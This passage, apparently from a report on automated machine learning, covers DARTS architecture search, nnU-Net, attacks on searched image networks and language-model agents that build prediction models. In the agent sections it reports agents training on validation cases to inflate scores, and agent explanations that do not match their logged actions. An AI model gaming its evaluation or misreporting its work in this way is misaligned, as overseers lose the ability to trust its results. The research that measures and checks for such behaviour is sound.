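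The four nodes can choose their inputs in 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 ways, and each of the eight remaining connections can have one of seven operations, which makes about a billion possible cells. DARTS designs two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks the image, so there are about 10¹⁸ possible networks. The search took four GPU days, compared with 2,000 for an earlier search that used reinforcement learning.

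Using separate validation data in step 3 matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of fitting α and *w* to the same combined data instead, and the resulting networks had errors of 4.16% and 3.56%, both worse than picking networks at random.

### The collapse towards skip connections

DARTS often fails on new problems, usually by filling the cell with skip connections. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on several search spaces, most of them simpler versions of the original. In one test, where each connection could be either a convolution or random noise, DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations.

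The validation error did not reveal this failure. In another test, Zela and colleagues used a space of 81 networks and trained all of them beforehand, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best network, then moved away from it after about 40 epochs, while the supernet's validation error levelled off. This resembles the overtuning that Schneider and colleagues measured in ordinary searches, but it also happens because the validation error is measured on the mixture, while the user gets a different network.

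There are two common explanations for why the search selects skip connections over other operations. First, a skip connection has no weights to train, so its output is useful from the start, when the convolutions are still close to random. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) was still addressing this problem seven years after DARTS. Second, a skip connection makes a deep supernet easier to train. *Differentiable Architecture Search with Random Features* (2022) points out that it therefore has two roles, as a candidate and as a training aid, and the search doesn't separate their effects on the score.

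Zela and colleagues propose stopping the search early. They track how sharply the validation error changes when α changes slightly, because discretisation changes α a lot and does more damage where the error is sensitive to α. Stopping when this sensitivity rises too fast reduced the test error from 6.95% to 4.17% in the search space with noise. In *DARTS-*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) object that a badly set threshold rejects good networks. They add a separate skip connection beside each mixture to aid training in place of the candidate skip connection, which then competes with the other operations on more equal terms.

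### How much the search contributes

Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories:

| Method | Search strategy | GPU days | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS | Gradual adjustment of a mixture | 4 | 2.76% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with weight sharing | 0.5 | 2.89% |
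| Best of 24 random networks | None | 4 | 3.29% |

DARTS classified 53 more of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly than the random baseline did. Li and Talwalkar then tested random search more fairly by stopping the training of poor candidates early, as in successive halving, and using about as much computing power as DARTS. The error fell to 2.85%, which was slightly lower than ENAS's error and amounted to nine more misclassified images than DARTS had.

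*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) explains how this can happen. It reports that more than 200 networks from the DARTS space, all trained in full, had accuracies within one percentage point of each other. Changing the training recipe affected accuracy much more than changing the network. The people who chose the set of operations and fixed the skeleton had already excluded nearly all the bad networks, so even one picked at random performed well.

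That conclusion is less secure for large datasets. *NASTransfer* (2020) found that the search method mattered more than training tricks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Trained with the same basic recipe, the DARTS network reached 72% accuracy and a network from a competing method reached 64%. It is also hard to tell how typical any published result is. Li and Talwalkar looked at 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods, and none came with everything needed to repeat the result exactly: the search code, the code for the final training, a record of any later tuning, and the random seeds.

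### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

A language model can now write the search space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose and test up to 160 networks for a task. The model then turned the best one into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and wrote up to eight alternatives for each slot. An ordinary evolutionary search then tried up to 160 combinations of these alternatives. The system, AgentNAS, beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, which included photographs, heart recordings and protein data. On seven of the 17 tasks, the researchers did not tell the model what the data were about, and it identified the subject for only one, a set of chess positions.

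The old finding about random search held up. Within the space the language model had written, random search and evolution each did better on three of the six tasks. On a task with tiled photographs, 160 random draws from this space reached an error of 11%, compared with 69% for 1,000 random draws from a much more general space. The evolutionary step improved results less reliably than the space did. Over ten repetitions, it significantly improved on the language model's own best design on three of the six tasks. On two others, it improved the validation score but not the test score. Weaker language models sometimes wrote slots that didn't work.

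Other projects use search where hardware limits are tight. *LLMForge* (2026) evolves small language models for devices such as phones and keeps the Pareto front of the designs that fit the hardware. Waymo has used architecture search for its driverless cars. In *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs* (2026), a language model sets the width of each layer. The paper warns that many generated programs fail and that reporting only the best one hides this. It counts failed code, missing logs and runs on the wrong dataset separately from valid results. Requesting the same breakdown from anyone who presents a network designed by an agent is sensible.

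### nnU-Net: rules instead of a search

Suppose the hospital wants software to outline tumours in CT scans. This task is called segmentation, and the standard network for it since 2015 has been the U-Net, which first shrinks an image to capture its overall content and then enlarges it again to draw exact borders. Isensee, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *nnU-Net*, argued that a plain U-Net is good enough if someone sets it up properly. Their program, whose name is short for "no new net", measures the dataset and derives most of the settings from fixed rules. These are the main ones:

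| What nnU-Net measures | What it does |
|---|---|
| Spacing of the voxels (3D pixels) | Resamples every scan to the typical spacing, with an exception for scans made of thick slices |
| Type of scan | For CT, rescales brightness with values from the whole dataset, because CT numbers have a physical meaning; for MRI, rescales each scan by itself |
| Typical scan size and available GPU memory | Starts with a training patch as large as a typical scan and shrinks it until the network and at least two patches fit in memory |
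| Patch size | Decides how often the network halves the image: 128 voxels allow five halvings, down to 4 |

nnU-Net uses the same loss function and training schedule for every dataset. Only a few decisions depend on validation results. It trains up to three versions of the network (one for 2D slices, one for 3D patches, and one that works in two stages for very large scans) and uses cross-validation to choose one or a pair. It also checks whether deleting small isolated regions from the output helps.

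In 2018 Isensee and colleagues entered nnU-Net in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition with ten tasks that allowed no manual adjustment between datasets. When they submitted their paper, nnU-Net had the highest average overlap with the experts' outlines on all seven tasks of the first phase, except for one structure in the brain tumour task. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) reported a stricter test on 19 datasets and 49 tasks. The team had developed nnU-Net's rules on the ten Decathlon datasets and applied them unchanged to the other nine. nnU-Net beat most of the competing methods, although their developers had tuned them for each task.

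Many researchers have since reported better networks. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) tested a range of them under equal conditions and found that many of the claimed improvements came from weak baselines or too few datasets. The best results still came from convolutional U-Nets built within the nnU-Net framework and scaled up to use modern hardware. Isensee led this study too, so it isn't an independent check.

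The rules are much easier to audit than a search. A reviewer can measure the voxel spacing, apply the rule and confirm the setting without training anything. If a file records the spacing in the wrong unit, the resampled size will look absurd, and the reviewer can trace the error to its source. DARTS, by contrast, selects a particular convolution only because its α ended up slightly larger than another, and a different random seed might have reversed the order. Most fixed rules also can't overfit to noise in the validation score, because they never use it.

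However, a reviewer who has approved the settings still doesn't know why the trained network outlined a particular spot. *VoxLogicA2* (2026), a paper on logic-based image analysis, points out that nnU-Net removes the need for expertise in configuration, but configuration can't make a learned model explainable. Users also don't have to look at the rules. *Spatial Normalization for Cross-Domain Retinal Layer Segmentation in Optical Coherence Tomography* (2026) ran the nnU-Net scripts as supplied and treated them as a black box, which is reasonable for a baseline but would not be for a tool that guides treatment.

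### Whether automatically designed networks are easier to attack

A network can be accurate and still be easy to manipulate. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared networks from ten search methods with seven well-known human designs. They trained all of them on the same image datasets with the same recipe and subjected them to five kinds of attack:

- evasion, where tiny changes to an image cause a wrong prediction;
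- poisoning, where false labels in the training data reduce accuracy;
- backdoors, where a hidden pattern triggers a prediction that the attacker has chosen;
- copying a model by querying it;
- membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.

The searched networks were generally more accurate than the human designs but more vulnerable to all five. For example, when a fifth of the labels in one dataset were false, the searched networks lost about four percentage points more accuracy.

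Pang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the performance estimate. Most searches evaluate candidates long before training is complete, so they favour networks that learn quickly at the start. Such networks respond smoothly and predictably to small changes. This makes them easy to train, but it also helps an attacker predict which small change to an image will have the desired effect. As this explanation predicts, the searched cells were mostly wide and shallow, and most contained more than one skip connection.

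To test the idea, Pang and colleagues made the DARTS cell deeper and replaced its skip connections with convolutions. The harder type of evasion attack then succeeded 66% of the time, down from 87%, and backdoor attacks succeeded 84% of the time, down from almost 100%. But the deeper network was more vulnerable to poisoning. The experiment supports the explanation but does not prove it, because they changed only the DARTS cell, and all the searches in the study used cell-based spaces.

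Other studies only partly agree. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) studied only evasion in *On Adversarial Robustness*. Under a simple attack on CIFAR-10, the DARTS network classified 59% of images correctly, compared with 52% for ResNet-18, a common human design. Under a stronger attack, DARTS fell to 7% and ResNet-18 to 24%. On ImageNet, the human designs did better under every attack. Some of these networks came pre-trained from their developers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

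*On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contradicts Pang and colleagues on membership inference. In one setting, nine of ten searched networks leaked less than any of the ten human designs. Pang and colleagues had tested only attackers who see the predicted label, while Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who see the model's confidence or its internals. Their training results suggest another reason for the disagreement. Trained on only 15,000 images, ResNet classified all of them correctly but only 66% of new ones. One of the DARTS networks got 80% of its training images right and 70% of new ones. A network that hasn't memorised its training data has less to leak, so the comparison probably reflects how closely each network fitted the data as well as who designed it. TENAS, a searched network that fitted its training data perfectly,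 was among the more vulnerable ones.

Several defences include resistance to attack among the search's objectives. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) searches for accuracy and robustness together, then trains the network on manipulated images, a standard defence called adversarial training. It also reports strong results on harder datasets and disputes the view that searched networks are inferior there. *NERO-Net* (2026) objects that studies relying on adversarial training can't separate the effect of the design from that of the training. Design still seems to matter, because when *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) applied adversarial training to every network in a search space, their accuracy under one attack ranged from about 40% to 70%. For backdoors, *Mithridates* (2023) measures how much poisoned data a model can absorb before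 it learns a planted pattern, and can add this resistance to an AutoML tool's objectives.

These studies show that a network's accuracy on clean images is no evidence that it resists attack, whether a person or an algorithm designed it. They tested published research methods on standard photographs, so a buyer can't conclude from them that a particular commercial model is unsafe.

### Reviewing a network without seeing its design

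A code-free platform typically shows the customer test scores, a count of each kind of mistake and perhaps some misclassified examples. It usually doesn't describe the layers of the network, the search space or the candidates it rejected. If the platform lets customers export the model, an engineer can often read the layers from the file, but not the reasons for choosing them. A reviewer can still learn a lot from the model's behaviour:

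- **Compare it with a documented network.** Train a standard design on the same data, or nnU-Net if the task is segmentation. If the scores are about equal, the documented network is the better choice for a high-stakes use.
- **Make ordinary changes to the test images.** Vary the brightness, add slight noise, rotate the image by a few degrees or use another scanner, and count how many predictions change. This doesn't measure resistance to a deliberate attack, but a model that fails it isn't ready for use.
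- **Train the model twice on the same data.** Two yes-or-no models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of cases, so compare individual predictions as well as the scores.
- **Compare confidence on training cases and new cases.** A large difference means that an outsider may be able to work out whose records were in the training data.
- **Find out who has access.** People who can add training data could poison it, and people who can send unlimited queries could copy the model. Hiding the confidence scores makes some attacks harder, but Pang and colleagues' membership attack needed only the labels.

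The strongest evasion tests use the network's internals, so a reviewer who can't inspect those internals can't rule out a weakness to evasion. If someone has a motive to fool the model, such as a fraudster sending altered documents to a bank, the reviewer should ask the vendor for the results of these tests or insist on a network that outsiders can inspect.

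## Handing the whole pipeline to a language-model agent

In the searches described so far, people prepare the data, set the limits of the search and decide how to test the result. A modelling agent can do all of this, which can save a lot of labour, but the agent then often designs the test it uses to choose between its own models.

### How an agent works through a task

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, which is a program that lets the model read files, write files and run commands on a computer. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, built a deliberately simple harness named Malena. A session with it goes like this:

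1. The agent receives the location of the data, a description of the task, a sample of the required output file and a time limit, usually 24 hours.
2. It runs short scripts to see what the columns contain and how large the files are.
3. It splits the labelled data, writes a pipeline, trains a model on one part and computes a validation score on the other. If the code crashes, the agent reads the error message and fixes the code.
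4. It registers a submission, meaning a file of predictions for the test cases, together with the validation score.
5. It changes the code, runs it again and registers any new submission. If the agent stops early, the harness tells it how much time is left and asks it to continue.
6. At the end, the harness takes the submission with the best validation score. The agent never sees a test score.

In the logged sessions, two strong models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, typically built one general pipeline and then spent most of their time changing parts of it. Towards the end, they mostly combined models into ensembles. Results improved quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after five to ten hours.

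In older harnesses, the model received a summary of the data and replied with a complete script, which the harness ran, sending back any error messages. Brilliantov and colleagues compared this design with one that gave the same language models direct access to a computer, and that access improved results more than any other change they tested.

### MLE-bench and its medals

Most research on modelling agents uses MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions. In these competitions, teams receive a dataset and a metric, and compete to make the best predictions for cases whose outcomes they can't see. MLE-bench scores an agent's predictions in the same way and ranks that score against the human teams' scores.

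An agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one on Kaggle. Kaggle gives at least a bronze to the top 40% of teams when fewer than 250 took part, to the top 100 when 250 to 999 did, and to the top 10% when 1,000 or more did. The medal rate is the share of runs that earn at least bronze.

Researchers also report an agent's percentile, the share of the human leaderboard it beats. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) prefer this measure in *AIRA2* because an agent can improve greatly on a hard task, such as from the 5th to the 55th percentile, without winning a medal.

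Even a high medal rate leaves much of a data scientist's job untested, because each competition's organisers have already chosen the outcome, the data and the metric. The competitions are also public, so a language model's training data may include winning solutions.

Some of the tasks contain leaks of their own. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four of the 30 they used. In one, the agent had to outline structures in kidney images, and the test folder included the correct outlines. In another, the agent had to locate a phone, and the test files included the log of a more accurate receiver. In a third, the test recordings of gestures had the answers attached. The fourth was missing the molecular structures that competitors had needed for their predictions. The benchmark's maintainers know about these faults but have put off fixing them because the changes would invalidate older results.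 Anyone comparing published medal rates should check which version of the tasks each team used.

### One session against elaborate systems

Many developers have built harnesses that direct the agent's work much more closely. MLEvolve keeps a tree of candidate scripts and decides which to extend next. Arbor has a coordinator that keeps a tree of ideas and gives each one to a separate worker. AiScientist can start sub-agents and keeps logs of what it has tried. The developers assume that a model working alone will lose track of its earlier work or search badly.

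Brilliantov and colleagues tested that assumption by giving each system the same language model, one GPU and 24 hours. The table shows medal rates on the 30 tasks after the repairs.

| Language model | Malena (one session) | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | Not reported |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
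| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | Not reported | 20.0% | 22.2% | Not reported |

With the two strongest models, the single session matched or beat every other system. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist scored slightly higher, but the differences were within the noise. The weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, did benefit from more direction. With that model, MLEvolve beat the single session by about ten percentile points, although their medal rates were similar. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that strong models have learned to do on their own what the harnesses were built to make them do.

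Their smaller experiments support the same conclusion. They had agents try to improve on earlier attempts, with different rules for choosing which one to build on, such as always using the latest or always using the best. No rule did significantly better than the others, or than starting afresh each time. Some additions made results worse. For example, when the harness sent messages about the elapsed time at fixed points, the medal rate on 29 tasks fell from 59% to 49%, perhaps because the messages distracted the agent.

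Malena is the team's own system, which could have biased the comparison, but they fixed bugs in the rival systems and tried other settings for them. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial models. The single session also cost more in language-model use, because it resends its entire history to the model at every turn. With GLM 5.2, a run cost about $12, compared with $2 for AiScientist. Renting the GPU for a day costs $24 to $85, so the difference matters little for a task that needs one anyway.

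### The selection gap

An agent that has produced 20 submissions must choose one using only its own validation scores. The selection gap is the difference in test score between the submission it picks and the best one it produced. Brilliantov and colleagues measured this gap on 14 tasks of intermediate difficulty, leaving out those that Gemma could solve and those that Kimi K3 could not. All the agents used GLM 5.2.

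| Set-up | Medal rate, agent's own choice | Medal rate, best submission | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 60.4% | 4.7 |
| One session, encouraged to use sub-agents | 45.2% | 47.0% | 1.8 |
| Three sessions that don't communicate | 52.4% | 60.7% | 8.3 |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% | 19.7 |

The three communicating agents did worse than the single session. Their best submissions won fewer medals, and they more often failed to pick those submissions. The estimates are rough because there were only 14 tasks, but the 22-point difference in final medal rate is too large to put down to chance. The three agents also had to share one machine, so each had less computing power.

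The most likely cause of the gap is that the validation scores are not comparable. Suppose one agent tests its model on a random split and reports an AUROC of 0.91, but the model will reach only 0.86 on new patients. Another agent tests on later dates and reports 0.88 for a model that will reach 0.87. The harness picks the first model because 0.91 is higher, although the second will do better on new patients. A single session usually keeps the same split throughout, so its scores are at least comparable with one another. On 29 tasks, the gap was 1.9 percentile points for the single session and 6.8 for a series of independent attempts. Brilliantov and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis and have not tested it directly.

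A small gap doesn't guarantee a good model. The session with sub-agents had the smallest gap in the table but won fewer medals than the session without them. In another experiment, the team started independent attempts from a shared workspace with a carefully designed validation split. The gap shrank from 5.4 to 2.0 percentile points, but mainly because the best submissions got worse. The submissions the agents chose were no better than before.

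Nobody can close the gap completely, either. The "best submission" is the one with the highest test score, and that score is partly due to luck, as is the validation score of the model that wins a hyperparameter search. Even an agent that knew the true quality of every model would therefore sometimes fail to choose it.

### Whether agents overfit their validation data

An agent that makes hundreds of attempts against one validation set might be expected to overtune, as ordinary searches often do. Earlier research seemed to confirm this. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. Other researchers had seen agents' results worsen as the search went on.

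Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that much of the damage came from how agents measured their own work. An agent might change its validation split between attempts, so that a weak model looks good on an easy split, or it might make a mistake in the scoring code. In one case, a bug produced a perfect validation score that no correctly scored candidate could beat.

Their system, AIRA2, doesn't let agents score their own candidates. Before the search starts, a program divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for comparing candidates and 10% for the final choice. Agents see the outcomes only for the training data. The program scores every candidate on the same cases in a separate environment, and uses the last 10% only after the search ends. The table shows the average percentile on 30 MLE-bench tasks, using eight GPUs and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

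| Who measures | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agents themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program, always on the same hidden cases | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Two more days of computing brought no improvement when the agents measured their own results, but results kept improving when the separate program measured them, even though the agents had a fifth less data to train on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the search had overfitted the 10% of the data used for comparing candidates. They found little sign of overfitting, because choosing the final model on that 10% worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. They blame the earlier failures on noisy and inconsistent measurement, but think true overfitting could still appear in longer searches.

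Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reached a similar result using a different method in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had agents based on Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. The agents could see their validation scores but not the validation data. Scores on a holdout set, which the agents never saw, closely followed the validation scores on all eight datasets.

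Bertran and colleagues think this happens because a good modelling strategy can be described briefly. Much of it consists of standard choices, such as the type of network and the training method, and a brief description is too short to capture the quirks of thousands of validation cases. To test the idea, they had a language model summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent given only the summary and the training data matched the original model, or came within 5% of its score, in 38 of 41 cases.

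They also tried telling the agent only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. The agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores, and limiting the feedback in this way makes it possible to calculate a guarantee. If *n* is the number of validation cases and *N* is the number of different records of yes-or-no answers that could have led to a model, then

|validation accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

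with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts and seven of them set a new best. The first attempt always does, and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible records. Bertran and colleagues want 95% confidence for all seven models together, so they use δ = 0.05/7 for each. With 5,000 validation cases, the seventh model's true accuracy is then within 4.7 percentage points of its validation accuracy. A hospital with 100 validation patients would get a margin of 33 points, and even the first model would have a margin of 17. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors are usually much smaller, but the guarantee is useless for such a small hospital dataset.

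The agents did overfit when the researchers made it easy. Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added false labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agent had trained on the validation cases. When fresh agents tried to reproduce the scores from a short summary, they failed for all 38 overfitted checkpoints and only six of the other 64. A reviewer could use the same test on an agent's work, but would have to train the model again.

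The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, overfitting was small when a program outside the agent's control measured every candidate on the same hidden cases. Problems appeared when agents measured their own candidates or could read the validation outcomes. But Bertran's validation sets had at least 5,000 cases, and hiding the outcomes doesn't make a small set less noisy. A hospital with 20 deaths should expect some overtuning even with a separate scoring program.

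### TabFM-Auto: an agent around a fixed model

An agent can also change the data while the model stays the same. Google's TabFM-Auto does this for TabFM, a tabular foundation model. Like most such models, TabFM doesn't use column names, so it can't identify a blood pressure of 0 as a missing measurement. The agent can read the names and write code that adds such knowledge to the data.

Fu and colleagues let the agent edit four functions, which clean the table, add features, choose which past cases TabFM sees, and adjust its predictions. After each edit, the agent gets a cross-validated score and decides what to try next, for up to 96 evaluations or six hours. The finished pipelines are short programs that a person can read. For intensive-care data, the agents added the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. For diabetes records, they grouped hundreds of diagnosis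 codes by organ system. The two configurations that Fu and colleagues examined closely cut the error by 7 to 8% on the 17 datasets with meaningful names or descriptions, and by 2 to 3% on datasets where the agents had to rely on statistical patterns.

TabFM-Auto's five configurations took the top five places in the paper's TabArena ranking, which left out TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo. But the headline ratings are based partly on test data that the search had already used. TabArena splits each dataset into three folds, tests on each in turn, and repeats this with new splits. To save money, Fu and colleagues ran the search only on the training data of the first train-test split (fold 0) and reused the resulting pipeline for all the others. That training data contains every test case of the next two folds and many of the later ones, so only the fold 0 test cases were new to the search.

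| System | Elo, all folds | Elo, fold 0 only |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with Claude Opus 5 | 2,013 | 1,951 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 1,994 | 1,843 |
| Antigravity with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,980 | 1,792 |
| Claude Code with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,958 | 1,863 |
| Codex with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,940 | 1,786 |
| TabFM+ (standard preparation, no agent) | 1,856 | 1,853 |
| TabFM alone | 1,785 | 1,790 |

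On fold 0, the best configuration still ranks first, but three of the five fall below TabFM+, and one falls slightly below TabFM alone. The ratings of the two systems without an agent barely change between the columns, while those of all five agent configurations drop by between 62 and 188 points. This pattern would be expected if access to the other test cases had helped the search. The evidence is weak, though, because using one split per dataset leaves margins of roughly 180 points either way. Fu and colleagues also point out that only the code carries over between folds, because it recalculates every average and frequency from each fold's own training data. The best configuration reduced error nearly as much on fold 0 as elsewhere. The advantage on fold 0 is clearest for predicting quantities. For predicting categories, as in the hospital example, two of the five configurations rate below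 TabFM alone.

One of the largest gains might also shrink in practice. For a dataset on employees' requests for access to company systems, the agents counted how often each employee role, manager and resource appeared in the training and test tables combined. One configuration's AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.89. Fu and colleagues allowed this counting because it doesn't use the outcomes. But a company that decides on each request as it arrives would have to make the counts without the later requests.

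The strongest argument for the design is a comparison with an agent that had the same language model, harness and time, but could train any type of model except TabFM. That agent's all-folds rating was 1,469, slightly below the 1,490 of AutoGluon 1.3. The version of TabFM-Auto with the same language model and harness scored 1,980, and most of its advantage comes from TabFM itself. Fu and colleagues argue that an agent choosing features, models and hyperparameters all at once can't easily tell a useful feature from a lucky training run.

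### Checking the decisions as well as the score

A pipeline can get a good final score despite a bad decision, such as putting the same patient's data in both the training and test sets. Of the 23 agent systems that Du and colleagues reviewed, 20 examined intermediate steps in some way, for example by checking that code ran or by estimating which step would improve the final score, but none systematically judged the decisions themselves. Those two checks can miss data leakage, because code with a leak can still run and the leak usually improves the score.

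Du and colleagues propose a separate evaluation agent that reads the modelling agent's logs, code and results. It has four parts:

- One part rates each decision for suitability, consistency, completeness, efficiency and risk.
- Another compares the agent's stated reasons with the records, to find invented facts or actions that don't match the explanation.
- A third tests the finished model for fairness, calibration, speed and resistance to noisy or missing data.
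- The last estimates how the result would have changed with a different decision.

To test the first part, they took 125 decisions from work on five datasets and inserted faults into 75 of them. The faults included rescaling the data before splitting it, shuffling records that should stay in time order, and using the outcome to build a feature. The evaluator flagged 68 of the 75 faults and wrongly flagged five of the 50 sound decisions. This gives a precision of 93%, a recall of 91% and an F1 score of 0.919.

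That score is less impressive than it looks. Because 60% of the decisions were faulty, a program that flagged every decision would score 0.75. Faults are probably much rarer in practice. If 50 of 1,000 decisions were faulty, an evaluator with the same error rates would catch about 45 of them and raise about 95 false alarms, so about one in three flags would be correct. The inserted faults were also well-known mistakes, and most of those the evaluator missed were the subtler ones.

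The prototype judged the decisions using fixed rules, with simulated noise added to the ratings, rather than a language model. Over 500 repetitions with different noise, the average F1 was 0.895, and only about one run in seven reached 0.919. The experiment shows that a checker working from logs could be useful, but not how well a real evaluation agent would perform. The part that checks the agent's reasons classified 45 of 60 short passages correctly, far more than simple keyword rules did, but it caught only half of the cases in which the agent's explanation didn't match its actions.

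Another approach checks each stage before the next one starts. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills*, present EvoML, which turns nnU-Net's rules into instructions for an agent. After each stage, ordinary code checks that the expected files exist and that every program finished properly. A language model then judges whether the result suits the task. In the paper's example, the agent rescaled CT scans with a method meant for MRI. The code ran and the files looked normal, but the language model flagged the mistake and returned the stage to the agent. Zhao and colleagues report that EvoML produced the best final model on all eight of their datasets. These checks depend on a written account of what each stage should produce, so they are most useful where experts have already worked out good rules. A discharge code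 in a hospital table would probably pass these checks unless someone had written down when clerks enter it.

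## Testing the finished model: evidence from medicine

A modelling agent, like a search program or a data scientist, finishes with a model and a score. Medical researchers find out whether doctors can rely on that score through a series of tests, each of which can reveal problems that the earlier ones miss:

1. In an internal test, developers score the finished model on a test set from the same source as the training data. This exposes memorised training cases and lucky search results.
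2. In external validation, researchers test the same model, unchanged, on patients from another place or period. A model may have learned to recognise one hospital's scanner or its habits of record-keeping. An internal test can't reveal this, because its patients come from that hospital too.
3. In a comparison with current practice, researchers apply the model and the existing method, such as a risk score or a specialist's judgement, to the same patients. An AUROC of 0.85 is no improvement if the existing score reaches 0.87.
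4. In a prospective study, the model makes predictions for new patients as they arrive. The most demanding kind is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whose doctors see the predictions, and researchers compare what happens to the two groups.

*Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care* recommends that randomised trials start small, to check that the model doesn't distract doctors, and later recruit hundreds or thousands of patients. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, a review of such trials, includes one that tested software for detecting signs of a weakly pumping heart in electrocardiograms. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients with the software and 1.6% without it, or one more diagnosis for every 200 patients. That difference depends on what doctors do after a warning, so it can't be calculated from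 an accuracy score.

### A hand-built model that went through the sequence

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Decision Support System for All Stages of Gastric Carcinogenesis*, took a model from an internal test to a prospective study, but not to a randomised trial. They wrote the model's code themselves, so it isn't an example of AutoML, but its results show what the later tests add. The model sorts images of the stomach lining into six classes, from normal to advanced cancer. The table shows the share of images it classified correctly.

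| | Internal test | Another hospital | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 1,869 images | 1,282 images | 522 examinations |
| All six classes | 90.3% | 85.3% | 89.3% |
| Early cancer | 78.2% | 76.3% | 50% |
| Normal stomach | 97.0% | 88.2% | 78.5% |

Overall accuracy fell at the other hospital and almost recovered in the prospective study. Much of that recovery came from the mix of patients. Nearly half of the patients in the prospective study had atrophy, a thinning of the stomach lining that the model recognises well, compared with a fifth of the images from the other hospital. The model got worse on normal stomachs at each stage, and in the prospective study it misdiagnosed about 26 of the 121 patients who had them.

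The prospective study also included only four early cancers, too few to reliably estimate how often the model would miss one. Two experienced endoscopists assessed the same cases without seeing the model's answers, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's.

### The first code-free models

In 2019 Livia Faes and colleagues published a feasibility study in which two physicians with no coding experience used Google's Cloud AutoML to build models from five public image datasets. Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of automated machine learning*, give the F1 scores:

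| Type of image | F1 |
|---|---|
| Eye, first task | 0.73 |
| Eye, second task | 0.97 |
| Chest, first task | 0.97 |
| Chest, second task | 0.49 |
| Skin | 0.91 |

The physicians used the same platform throughout, so the large differences must come from the datasets and the difficulty of the tasks. So a clinic can't assume that a platform that succeeds on one kind of image will succeed on another.

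The choice of platform matters as well. Korot, Guan and colleagues (2021) compared six platforms on four medical image datasets in *Code-free deep learning for multi-modality medical image classification*. Average F1 was 0.94 for Amazon, 0.92 for Google, 0.91 for MedicMind and 0.89 for Microsoft, but only 0.74 for Clarifai and 0.72 for Apple. On one dataset Amazon reached 0.99 and Apple 0.52. A doctor who had tried only Apple's software might have concluded that the images didn't contain enough information to classify them.

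### A high score and missed fractures

In *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs*, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026) used Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform to build a fracture detector from 420 public X-ray images, 130 of which showed fractures. Training took less than two hours and required no code. On 42 test images, the model's average precision was 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. But at the platform's default threshold of 0.50, it detected only 77% of the fractures, while correctly classifying 97% of the images without fractures.

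Average precision, another name for AUPRC, depends only on how the model ranks the images, while recall also depends on the threshold, so both results can be right. The team kept only percentages, not the counts behind them, so estimating the uncertainty in recall requires assumed counts. If 13 of the 42 test images showed fractures, the same share as in the full dataset, and the model found 10, the results would match all the published percentages. The 95% confidence interval for recall would then run from about 46% to 95%, so the model might miss anywhere from one in 20 fractures to more than half of them. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points either way would take a test set with about 70 fractures.

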